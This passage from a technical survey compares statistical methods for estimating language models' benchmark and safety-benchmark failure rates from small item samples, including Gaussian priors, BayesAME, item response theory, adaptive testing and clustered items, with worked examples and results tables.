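The plain average of randomly drawn items had an error of 6.7 points, so greedy selection with either kind of text covariance did worse than using no model. A likely reason is that wrong covariances lead the evaluator to run items that only appear to represent many others, and then to draw the wrong conclusions from the scores. When items are drawn at random, wrong covariances can cause only the second problem.

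The error also depends on the text representation. In a small trial with 50 items from StrategyQA, it ranged from 4.3 points with the best of four representations to 9.0 with the worst.

### When the reference models are unlike the target

The worst results in the tests were for Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K. The plain average of about 13 random items was off by 6.3 points, while the Gaussian estimate was off by 32.3 points with random items and 29.8 with chosen ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same dataset, the errors were 7.6, 20.6 and 11.6 points, in the same order.

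Items that every reference model passes help explain such errors. They have a mean of zero and a variance of zero, so the estimate counts each one as a certain pass. Even if the target is run on such an item and fails it, the estimate does not change, because step 5 multiplies the correction by a covariance of zero. Suppose the reference models all pass the same 80 per cent of a pool, and a weaker target fails a quarter of those items. The estimate then misses 20 percentage points of failures, no matter how many items are run.

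A covariance matrix estimated from r reference models has at most r − 1 independent directions. With 15 reference models and 1,500 items, at most 14 numbers therefore determine how the target model's results can differ from the average under the prior.

To reduce the harm, Huang and colleagues group models by their results on other benchmarks and use only references from the target's own group. In an experiment with 78 combinations of target and benchmark and 20 items each, they compared several ways of choosing the references:

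| Reference models | Combinations with an estimate | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the target | 78 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |
| Target's group | 78 | 3.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Target's group, if it has at least three references | 61 | 2.7 points | 1.1 points |

Grouping alone gave a larger average error than using every reference model. The benefit came from giving no estimate when the group was too small. Judging from the two averages, the average error in the 17 combinations without an estimate would have been about 8 points, so this rule finds many of the bad cases.

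Grouping models by their results also raises false alarms. When Huang and colleagues grouped the models by their SVAMP results, Qwen3 32B fell outside the main group, along with Gemma 3 12B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yet the Gaussian estimate with chosen items worked well for Qwen3: its average error was 1.6 points, compared with 7.9 for the plain average. Grouping also requires the target model's results on other benchmarks, which a new model may not have.

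### When ProEval's error bound is informative

ProEval comes with a theorem about the error from learning the prior. Let F̂ be the estimate with the learned prior and F* the estimate that the true prior would give from the same scores. If r is the number of reference models, N the number of items in the pool and k the number of items run, then with probability 1 − δ

|F̂ − F*| ≤ √(κ + σ²) × √[4N(k + 1 + 2√(kL) + 2L − 2/r) / ((r − k − 2)δ)]

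where L = ln(4N/δ) and κ is an upper limit on the prior variance of any item. The bound does not cover the distance from F* to the actual failure rate.

Huang and colleagues state that the bound is informative only if the number of reference models grows faster than the number of items. They suggest that a developer could meet this condition by scoring many checkpoints of a model during training.

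In practice, the bound is informative only with far more reference models than items. For a pool of 1,500 items, a budget of 15, κ + σ² = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, it falls below 100 percentage points only with about two million reference models. The formula also requires r > k + 2. With at most 15 references and a 1 per cent budget, eight of the nine datasets in the tests don't meet this requirement. The bound is so loose because the proof limits the error on every item at once and doesn't account for errors on different items cancelling out.

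### BayesAME: grouping items that look alike

Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026), in *BayesAME*, use a different Gaussian prior that avoids certain passes. They put all items with identical reference scores into one bucket and give the target an unknown ability on each bucket. The prior mean of that ability is the bucket's average reference score. For pass-or-fail items, the prior covariance between two buckets is

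α e^(−βd)

where d is the share of reference models that passed the items in one bucket and failed those in the other. Every bucket has a prior variance of α, including the bucket that all the reference models passed, so a surprising failure there changes the estimate. The method refits α and β to the target's own scores after every 50 items.

One drawback is that this covariance can never be negative. The prior therefore could not represent how the two kinds of failure offset each other in the earlier pool of harmful and harmless requests, where a cautious model fails the harmless ones and a permissive model fails the harmful ones.

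BayesAME also uses the observed scores for items already run and the prior only for the rest. In the three-item example, ProEval's estimate includes 0.835 for item B, even though the target failed it. Replacing the predictions for B and C with their observed scores, 1 and 0, and keeping the prediction of 0.990 for A gives a failure rate of 0.663. If the target would also fail A, the true rate is 0.667.

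Cordero Encinar and colleagues choose the next item to maximise the expected information gain about the average score. This gain is largest for the item that leaves the smallest variance in the average score, so the rule is again greedy variance reduction. The previous section's bound on greedy selection's variance is not useful here, because the method sets the noise variance to 0.0001 when choosing items.

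Choosing items in groups of two or five instead of one at a time gave about the same results, which suggests that looking only one step ahead does little harm on these benchmarks.

### Deciding when to stop

Most selection methods leave the budget to the evaluator. BayesAME instead stops when two conditions hold:

- The estimate has stayed within a narrow range, such as half a percentage point, over the last 30 items.
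- The 95 per cent credible interval for the average score is narrower than a limit set by the evaluator. A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with the stated probability, according to the posterior. In the experiments, the limit was between 0.5 and 3 percentage points.

Requiring both conditions helps prevent testing from ending just because the estimate has briefly stopped changing. But the width of the interval depends on the same prior used to choose the items, so the second condition is only as reliable as that prior.

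Cordero Encinar and colleagues also extended the method to several target models at once. The extension first runs every target on the same random tenth of the items to learn how the targets' scores correlate. It needed fewer items when the targets behaved alike, but was slightly less accurate than separate estimates when they did not.

### Why BayesAME reverts to random selection

All the items in a bucket share one ability in the prior, but the target may pass some and fail others. This matters little when almost every item has its own bucket. But if one bucket holds hundreds of items, the selection rule can't distinguish between them, and an error in that bucket's ability has a large effect on the estimate. Cordero Encinar and colleagues found that greedy selection biased the estimate when nearly all items had unique reference scores but one bucket was much larger than the rest.

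BayesAME therefore chooses items greedily only if the number of buckets is within ten of the number of items. Otherwise it draws them at random, so that each bucket's expected share of the sample matches its share of the pool. It also corrects for buckets that the draw over- or under-represents.

This happens often with pass-or-fail scores. With half of the available reference models, the method reverted to random selection on three of six benchmarks, even though the target and reference models came from the same collection. On MMLU-Pro, about 77 reference models were not enough to distinguish 1,890 items. A pool with a low failure rate is especially likely to have this problem, because most of its items are passed by every reference model.

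The other three benchmarks allow a comparison of chosen and random items under the same statistical model. The measure is a weighted sum of errors over all budgets, with larger budgets counting more, so only the relative sizes mean anything:

| Benchmark | Random items, plain average | Random items, BayesAME estimate | Chosen items, BayesAME estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 76.5 | 66.4 | 61.5 |
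| BBH | 50.4 | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| IFEval | 72.5 | 56.1 | 49.5 |

Choosing the items accounts for a little over a quarter of the total improvement, close to its share in ProEval's tests. These results show that careful selection can help, but they also support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that most of the improvement comes from the statistical model. Cordero Encinar and colleagues nevertheless present the results as overturning Zhang and colleagues' doubts about selection.

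The measure falls much further, to 30.6 on GPQA, when each score is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. But this version requires access to those probabilities, and it estimates their average rather than a failure rate.

In the same tests, the ProEval estimate did worse than the plain average of a random sample in 11 of 12 comparisons, counting both kinds of score. Cordero Encinar and colleagues ran it without the rule that withholds doubtful estimates. Their measure also gives most weight to large budgets, where ProEval's estimate can remain wrong even after the target has run most of the pool, because it averages estimated tendencies instead of observed scores. These poor results are compatible with ProEval's good results at 7 to 20 items.

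### Choosing whole benchmarks

Smola applies a Gaussian model to whole benchmarks instead of single items. An evaluator runs a new language model on a few benchmarks and predicts its scores on the others from the correlations among past models' scores. Smola evaluates these predictions by their R², which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than the past average.

The explained variance of a selection is the share of each benchmark's variance that the selected benchmarks explain, summed over all benchmarks. If the estimated correlations were exact, the selection's R² would follow directly from this sum. Maximising it minimises the total variance of the prediction errors, as V-optimality does. Facility location is a simpler alternative that counts only each benchmark's similarity to its closest match among the selected ones. With squared correlations as the similarities, its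 value never exceeds the explained variance.

Researchers who place sensors often maximise information instead, and Smola explains why this works badly for prediction. His example has seven benchmarks: three near-identical chemistry tests, two others weakly correlated with chemistry, a slightly noisy average of those two, and an outlier uncorrelated with the rest.

- Explained variance and facility location first select a chemistry test, which predicts the other two. They then add the average, which predicts both of its parts.
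- Entropy measures how uncertain the selected scores are jointly. After a chemistry test it adds the outlier, since the selected test predicts that score worst, but the outlier says nothing about any other benchmark.
- Mutual information between the selected and unselected scores first favours the benchmark that all the others together predict best. That is the average, a reasonable choice here, but its third pick is a second chemistry test, which adds almost nothing.

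The same problem occurs with real data. In a table that combined nine leaderboards, mutual information usually first selected the overall score of Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark. According to the estimated correlations, the other benchmarks explained 95 per cent of that score's variance. But on its own, the score predicted the others with an R² of only 0.17, compared with 0.53 for a set of astronomy questions.

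Entropy and mutual information are poor criteria for selecting items when they measure information about something the evaluator doesn't need to know. BayesAME's information gain doesn't have this problem, because it measures information about the average score itself.

Smola compared the objectives on 11 tables of scores, each time hiding a tenth of the models and predicting their results. These are the average R² values with five selected benchmarks on the four main tables:

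| Table | Models × benchmarks | Scores available | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| MTEB (text representations) | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Nine leaderboards combined | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
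| BenchPress | 83 × 49 | 34% | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

In 32 comparisons with each method, covering all 11 tables and selections of three, five or ten benchmarks, facility location was significantly better than mutual information in 15, entropy in 15 and random selection in 16. It was never significantly worse than any of these three. Explained variance was significantly better than facility location in six comparisons, but by no more than 0.005. An earlier version of the paper recommended mutual information, but Smola withdrew this advice after finding that its comparison with entropy depended on how rounding errors broke a tie.

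Careful selection matters most when the budget is very small. On MTEB, facility location led random selection by 0.157 with one benchmark, but with five the lead was only 0.023 and not significant. Accounting for differences in length can matter more than the choice of objective. With a budget of 1 per cent of the MMLU questions, facility location reached an R² of 0.836 when it took each subject's length into account and only 0.373 when it did not, compared with 0.707 for random selection.

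The guarantees for greedy selection apply to the objective computed from estimated correlations, so they don't ensure accurate predictions when those estimates are poor. For five BenchPress benchmarks chosen by explained variance, the estimated correlations implied an R² of 0.756, but the actual value was −0.085, worse than always predicting the past average. On the MMLU subjects, with thousands of models and no missing scores, the implied and actual values were 0.921 and 0.920. A table for choosing single items usually has far more items than models, so its estimated correlations are likely to be closer in reliability to those from BenchPress than to those from MMLU. Evaluators can check this by hiding some reference models and comparing the implied accuracy with the actual accuracy on those models.

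### What a Gaussian gets wrong about passes and failures

A Gaussian variable can take any value, but a failure score is 0 or 1, so the model can predict failure probabilities outside the range 0 to 1. In the three-item example, the predicted probability of failing item A is 0.990. With the noise variance set to zero, the same two results would give 1.14.

The Gaussian model also misrepresents uncertainty. For a fixed prior and noise variance, the posterior variance is the same whether the target passes every item or fails half of them. But a random sample needs about five times as many items to reach a given standard error when the failure rate is 50 per cent as when it is 5 per cent. Gaussian intervals are symmetric, so they can extend below zero. For example, an estimated failure rate of 1 per cent with a standard error of 1 percentage point gives a 95 per cent interval from about −1 to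 3 per cent.

Non-Gaussian scores affect estimates of the average less than they affect the intervals. Smola notes that the Gaussian prediction is the best linear one for squared error whatever the distribution of the scores, as long as the means and covariances are right. A nonlinear prediction could still be better, but of the two more flexible methods he tried, one was not significantly better and the other was far worse.

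Attempts to respect the limits of 0 and 1 have also worked poorly so far. Huang and colleagues tried rounding each item's expected score to 0 or 1, which raised the average error for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 1.5 to 2.9 points when the covariances came from reference scores. Rounding discards small risks. If the target had a 10 per cent chance of failing every item, the rounded estimate would be zero. They also tried a model designed for two-valued scores, which had an error of 16.5 points on StrategyQA, compared with 6.2 for the plain average of a random sample.

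Cordero Encinar and colleagues applied an S-shaped transformation that keeps every probability between 0 and 1. On GPQA, the transformed model was less accurate than the plain Gaussian, whether they chose the items or drew them at random. With the transformation, the average no longer has an exact formula, and they attribute the lower accuracy to the approximations used instead.

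## Selecting items with item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1 by describing each item with an S-shaped curve. Psychologists developed it for scoring exams. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) notes that the GRE and the GMAT have used adaptive tests based on IRT.

In the two-parameter logistic model, a target with ability θ passes an item with probability

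p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

and fails it with probability 1 − p. The difficulty b is the ability at which the target has an even chance. The discrimination a, which is positive, sets how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point.

### The information in one answer

In a linear model with one parameter, an item's information is the square of its feature divided by the noise variance. The same rule works here if the slope of the curve takes the place of the feature. The slope of p is ap(1 − p) and the variance of a pass-or-fail score is p(1 − p), so the item's Fisher information about θ is

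I = [ap(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = a²p(1 − p)

For an item with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 1, this gives:

| Target's ability | Chance of failing | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 0.07 |
| 0 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.07 |

Information adds up across items if the answers are independent once θ is fixed. With a standard normal prior for θ, the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1/√(1 + total information). Sixteen items like this one give a standard error of 0.24 for a target with ability 1, but 0.69 for a target with ability 3, which passes nearly all of them.

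With a single ability θ, the evaluator doesn't have to choose between optimality criteria. The predicted failure rate always falls as θ rises, so the items that best determine θ also best determine the predicted failure rate. The best set is the k items with the most information at the true value of θ, which the evaluator doesn't know. Choosing the best items for estimating θ therefore requires already knowing θ, a problem that does not arise in the linear model with known noise.

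### A fixed subset for every target

One way around this is to choose items that work well on average for the reference models, whose abilities the evaluator can estimate from their full results. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) compared several such methods on six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. Their Total Fisher method adds up each item's information over the reference models and selects the items with the largest totals. Their greedy Marginal Fisher method adds, at each step, the item that most reduces the sum of the reference models' standard errors.

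Total Fisher and Marginal Fisher can select very different items. Suppose one reference model is weak and the other strong. Each easy item gives 1.0 units of information about the weak model and none about the strong one, while each hard item gives 0.8 units about the strong model and none about the weak one. With a budget of ten items, Total Fisher selects ten easy ones, which leaves the strong model's standard error at 1.0. Marginal Fisher selects five of each, which gives standard errors of 0.41 for the weak model and 0.45 for the strong one.

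Spagliardi and colleagues don't give a guarantee for Marginal Fisher, but one follows if the formula includes the prior. Let Iⱼₘ be item j's information at the ability of reference model m. Running the set S reduces the summed standard errors by

f(S) = Σₘ [1 − 1/√(1 + uₘ)], where uₘ = Σ Iⱼₘ over the items j in S

The function 1 − 1/√(1 + u) is increasing and concave, because its slope, ½(1 + u)^(−3/2), is positive and falls as u grows. Item j always adds the same Iⱼₘ to uₘ, so it reduces the standard error by less when other items have already made uₘ large. Each model's term is therefore monotone and submodular, and so is the sum over models, which means that greedy selection achieves at least 63 per cent of the largest possible reduction.

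Without the prior, the standard errors start at infinity, so guaranteeing a share of the reduction has no meaning. Even with the prior, the guarantee is weak. If the best set cuts the average standard error from 1 to 0.2, greedy selection could cut it only to 0.49 and still meet the guarantee.

### Averaging over a prior

An evaluator can also average each item's information over a prior for the target's ability, which changes which items look best. Doubling an item's discrimination quadruples its peak information but only doubles the area under its information curve, because the curve becomes narrower. A highly discriminating item is therefore risky when the ability is very uncertain, since it provides little information if its difficulty is far from the target's ability.

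With a prior, greedy selection also has a guarantee for information gain. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that information gain is submodular under certain conditional independence assumptions. IRT makes such an assumption by treating answers as independent given the target's abilities. So an evaluator who greedily chooses a fixed set of items to maximise expected information gain about those abilities gets at least 63 per cent of the best possible gain, however many abilities there are.

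### Updating after every answer

Adaptive testing breaks the circle by estimating the ability along the way:

1. Start with the prior mean as the ability estimate.
2. Run the item with the most information at the current estimate.
3. Re-estimate the ability from the prior and all the answers so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

Suppose a pool has one item at each half-unit of difficulty, all with a discrimination of 2. Here the estimate is the most probable ability under the posterior:

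| Difficulty of item run | Result | Ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0 | Pass | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | Fail | 0.16 | 0.59 |

The next item would have a difficulty of −0.5, the closest remaining value to 0.16.

A test may need only a tiny fraction of the item pool. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates a language model's ability from 50 of 37,682 questions. But *Item Response Theory* (2021) explains that choosing the most informative item often works poorly at the start, when the ability estimate is inaccurate, even though it is efficient in the long run.

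Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this procedure to language models during training. They fitted the item parameters to the results of 102 other models, then tested between 61 and 94 checkpoints of each of six models. One measure was how far a model's predicted rank was from its actual rank on another benchmark of the same skill. The other was how much the score fluctuated between checkpoints, relative to its overall change. Lower is better for both:

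| Measure | Items | Random items, plain average | Random items, IRT ability | Adaptive items, IRT ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation | 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Using IRT accounted for most of the improvement in predicted ranks, and choosing items adaptively accounted for most of the reduction in fluctuation. The procedure can also stop once the standard error is small enough. For one model on one benchmark, it needed about 20 items early in training and over 80 midway through.

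Neither measure is the error in an estimated failure rate, and choosing items to measure ability can make that error larger. Adaptive tests of 100 items from MMLU contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in random samples. Avoiding these questions improves the measure of ability, but they still count towards the failure rate on the pool.

### What adaptive submodularity would require

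The 63 per cent guarantee for greedy selection compares fixed sets. An adaptive test is a policy, a rule for choosing the next item after any sequence of results. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extend the guarantee to policies under two conditions on an item's expected gain given the results so far:

- The expected gain is never negative.
- The expected gain never increases as more results come in, whatever those results are.

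The greedy policy then achieves, on average over the prior, at least 63 per cent of the value of the best policy with the same budget.

Information gain in an IRT model can violate the second condition. Suppose the target's ability is low with probability 0.90, medium with probability 0.05 and high with probability 0.05. Medium and high targets pass item A, and only high targets pass item B. (Very discriminating items behave almost like this.) Before any items are run, B has an expected gain of 0.29 bits. If the target passes A, it is equally likely to be medium or high, so B's expected gain rises to 1 bit.

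If the target fails A, its ability must be low and B adds nothing. The target has only a 0.1 probability of passing A, so B's gain after A averages 0.1 bits, less than its original 0.29 bits. The guarantee therefore still holds for fixed sets but not for adaptive selection. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) likewise notes that the guarantee for choosing questions by information gain no longer holds once the answers guide later choices.

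Some other objectives do have guarantees. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) uses adaptive submodularity to prove guarantees for identifying a hypothesis from noisy answers. *Quality meets Diversity* (2021) proves the 63 per cent guarantee for the part of its adaptive testing method that scores how well the questions cover a list of concepts. But covering the concepts well does not ensure a precise estimate of ability or of the failure rate.

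### Several abilities bring back the matrices

A single ability describes some pools badly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variation in the models' abilities across the benchmarks, while three explained 77 per cent. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). The invented pool of harmful and harmless requests has a similar trade-off.

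With several abilities, θ becomes a vector, and each item has a vector K of loadings, which measure how much the item depends on each ability. The item's information is the matrix a²p(1 − p)KKᵀ. The variance of any one ability's estimate is found by inverting the sum of these matrices, so it no longer depends on a single total. Running a harmless request can make a harmful one more informative about the overall failure rate, so the argument from concavity no longer holds.

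*The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) shows that information about a quantity is submodular if the observations are independent given that quantity, but not in general. With one ability, θ, knowing the predicted failure rate is equivalent to knowing θ, so the condition holds. With several abilities, a cautious target and a permissive one can have the same failure rate but different patterns of answers, so the condition can fail.

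The evaluator must therefore choose a matrix criterion. If the abilities are held at their current estimates, D-optimality with a prior is still submodular. For A-, V- and c-optimality, greedy selection gives a variance at most 1/(1 − e^(−1/(1 + h))) times the lowest possible. If the abilities have independent standard normal priors and each K has length 1, h is at most a²/4, where a is the largest discrimination in the pool. With discriminations up to 2, h is at most 1 and the factor is at most about 2.5. A single item with a discrimination of 6 can raise h to 9 and the factor to about 10.5. These bounds apply to selection at one set of assumed abilities, not to the whole adaptive test.

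### Predicting unseen tasks

Krumdick and colleagues used an item response model with one general ability that affects every item and several more specific abilities. Their data covered 109,564 items from 27 benchmarks. They repeatedly fitted the item parameters using 55 of their 65 AI models and tested the other ten. Their adaptive V-optimal selection predicted performance on unseen tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 after 128.

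Their version of V-optimality minimises the variance of the predicted log-odds of passing, not of the pass probability. An item that the target model will almost certainly pass can therefore count as much as one it has a 50% chance of passing, although errors in the first item's log-odds hardly affect the estimated pass rate.

Items also differ greatly in cost. One question about faulty tables cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as one about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues divided each item's score by its average token cost for earlier models, which reduced the tokens needed for a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the cheapest items worked much less well. Dividing by cost is cost-effective greedy selection without the comparison to the best single item, so it would have no constant-factor guarantee even if the objective were submodular.

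The extra abilities mattered less when the goal was to estimate performance on a single benchmark. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Method | 16 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, adjusted towards earlier models' average | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Linear regression | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| One ability, items chosen by Fisher information | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Several abilities, V-optimal items | 5.5 | 3.4 |

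Krumdick and colleagues compared each prediction with the target's score on 128 other items, which is a noisy measure. For a target that passes 80 per cent of the time, even a perfect estimate of the pass probability would differ from that score by about 2.8 percentage points on average. Much of the error in the last column may therefore come from noise in the comparison score.

### Ranking models by safety

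Spagliardi and colleagues tested ten held-out models at a time and measured what they call agreement: the rank correlation between the models' order on the chosen items and their order by safety score on the full benchmark. Except on SafetyBench, the table uses the smallest budget they tried at which adaptive selection reached 0.90:

| Benchmark | Items in benchmark | Items run | Adaptive | Fixed (Marginal Fisher) | Random, plain average |
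|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Adaptive selection saved 99.9 per cent of the runs on AIR-Bench and between 80 and 95 per cent on Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafetyTests and WMDP. Marginal Fisher saved 99.8 per cent on AIR-Bench and between 80 and 92 per cent on the other three. Random selection did as well on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, it reached an agreement of 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection had not reached that level with 3,000. Total Fisher had an agreement of only 0.68 with 51 items from Anthropic Red Team, the largest shortfall from Marginal Fisher in these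 comparisons.

These savings apply to ranking models, not to estimating their failure rates. Estimates that halved every model's failure rate would agree perfectly with the true ranking, but would be 20 percentage points too low for a model that fails 40% of the time.

The difference between ability and failure rate matters most when scores saturate. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models gave safe answers more than 95 per cent of the time, but their fitted abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models with safety scores of 95.7 and 99.9 per cent could differ by almost five units of ability, while their failure rates differed by only 4.2 percentage points. A score of 99.9 per cent on 1,000 items means a single failure, so such a model's fitted ability depends heavily on one answer and the prior.

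Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured errors in the score itself. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the error with about ten adaptively chosen items was 18 to 34 per cent lower than with ten random items. With 25 items, it was 4 to 21 per cent lower. With 50, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks, although adaptive selection still had rank correlations of at least 0.90 on seven. Both methods predicted the full score with the same kind of regression, so the comparison isolates the effect of item choice.

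### Turning an ability into a failure rate

Adaptive tests favour items that the target has about an even chance of passing. The share of those items that it fails therefore tends towards one half, whatever its failure rate on the pool. To estimate that rate, the evaluator keeps the observed results and uses the IRT curves for the rest:

F̂ = [failures observed + Σ (1 − pⱼ(θ̂)), over the items j not run] / N

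She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, tested this estimate on a data-analysis agent with a benchmark of 519 questions. They fitted the item parameters to 287 earlier runs and predicted the pass rates of 287 later ones. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Method | 100 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed subset spread across difficulties | 2.65 | 1.40 |
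| Adaptive, one ability and equal discriminations | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive, several abilities, D-optimal | 1.97 | 1.03 |

The conditions were favourable, since every reference result came from an earlier run of the same agent. She and Lin nevertheless deployed the fixed subset because it was simpler to operate. The subset's estimate combines the IRT predictions with a weighted average of the observed scores, and gives the observed scores more weight if the IRT predictions were inaccurate on past runs. An adaptive test can't fall back on its observed scores in this way, because its items do not represent the pool.

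Misfit affects the estimate through the predictions for items not run. Suppose a pool has 800 easy items with a difficulty of −3 and 200 hard ones with a difficulty of 0, all with a discrimination of 1.5. The evaluator runs 50 hard items and the target fails 25, so the ability estimate is 0. The curves predict failure on half of the other hard items and on 1.1 per cent of the easy ones, which gives an estimated overall failure rate of 10.9 per cent. Under the IRT model, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points.

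Suppose the target really fails 5 per cent of the easy items, which makes the true rate 14 per cent. The adaptive test would not reveal this, because it favours hard items, each of which has 23 times as much information as an easy one. With 50 items, its typical error is about 3.4 points, still better than the 4.8 points of a random sample. With 200 items, the adaptive test has included every hard item and its estimate is 3.1 points too low, while the random sample's standard error has fallen to 2.2 points. This kind of misfit could explain why random selection caught up in the tests by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

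Errors in the item parameters also matter, because selection favours items whose discrimination is overestimated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the item response model separately to two halves of their set of language models. The 25 AdvBench items with the highest discriminations in one half kept, on average, only 28 per cent of that discrimination in the other. Priors that restrained extreme values raised this to 68 per cent. Since information depends on the square of the discrimination, a², even 68 per cent suggests that the evaluator would overstate those items' information by a factor of about two.

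Items that every reference model passes are a problem here too, because the data can't determine their curves. IRT studies often drop these items, but they still belong to the pool. If a target fails 50 of 1,000 items and none of the 400 that the evaluator dropped, its failure rate is 5 per cent on the whole pool but 8.3 per cent on the remaining 600. Krumdick and colleagues keep such items in the average by predicting that the target will get the same result as the reference models. This treats items that every reference model passed as certain passes, as the Gaussian model does.

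## When test items share errors

The linear, Gaussian and item response models all assume that the variation their parameters don't explain is independent across items. Test items often violate this assumption. For example, ten questions may be about the same passage, fifty red-team prompts may come from one template, or a single grader may score the whole pool.

### Helpful and harmful correlation

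Two items' scores can be correlated because both depend on the target's parameters, such as its caution. Every selection method relies on this kind of correlation.

Residual correlation is the correlation between items that remains once the statistical model's parameters are fixed. A target that misreads a passage will get most of the questions about it wrong, whatever its general ability. The second wrong answer adds little information, but a formula that assumes independent noise counts it as new evidence. How much of the correlation is residual depends on the statistical model. A covariance matrix learned from reference models can capture a passage's effect, while a statistical model with a single ability parameter leaves it in the residuals.

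If the evaluator draws individual items at random from a fixed pool and reports their average, the variance formula from the first section stays exact even when the items are clustered, because every pair of items is equally likely to enter the sample. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a general result that whether to adjust for clusters depends on how the data were sampled, not on correlation alone. The evaluator does need to adjust after choosing items in groups, when drawing conclusions about passages or attacks outside the pool, or when computing the variance from a model with independent noise.

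### What a cluster costs

Suppose the evaluator runs k items in clusters of m. Each score has variance σ², and two scores in the same cluster have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains k variances of σ² and, for each item, m − 1 covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

(σ² / k) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is called the design effect, and k divided by it is the effective sample size. For 100 items in clusters of 10 with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the effective sample size is about 27. At a failure rate of 5 per cent, the standard error rises from 2.2 to 4.2 percentage points. Running more items from the same ten clusters barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of clusters divided by ρ, which is about 33 here.

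Even a weak correlation within clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the clusters are large. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages influence language models' judgments, a correlation of 0.066 within clusters of about 133 gave 8,387 scores an effective sample size of 870.

Clusters also make a test more likely to miss failures altogether. If a target fails 5 per cent of the time, 100 independent items have a 0.6 per cent chance of showing no failures. If the items form ten independent clusters whose members always pass or fail together, the chance is 60 per cent. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that any positive correlation within clusters makes a result with no failures more likely.

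A selection algorithm can make shared errors a problem by choosing too many items from the same cluster. Suppose a pool has 10,000 items in clusters of ten, and all the items have the same features and noise variance. Ten whole clusters give as much information as 27 independent items, while one item from each of 100 clusters gives about as much as 100. An algorithm that assumes independent noise rates every set of 100 items equally, so it may choose the ten whole clusters.

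### Measured clustering in language-model benchmarks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors that allow for clusters with ones that do not, using results from Anthropic's models. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, made a similar comparison for questions about industrial maintenance, which they generated from 118 expert-written rules. The last two columns follow from the ratios if all clusters in a benchmark are the same size:

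| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors | Implied design effect | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 |
| MGSM (translated problems) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H (passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| DiagnosticIQ (rules) | 5,180 | 118 | 3.2 | 10.2 | 0.22 |

MGSM has ten versions of each problem and closely matches the worked example. The adjustment is hardly necessary for RACE-H because it has only three or four weakly correlated questions per passage.

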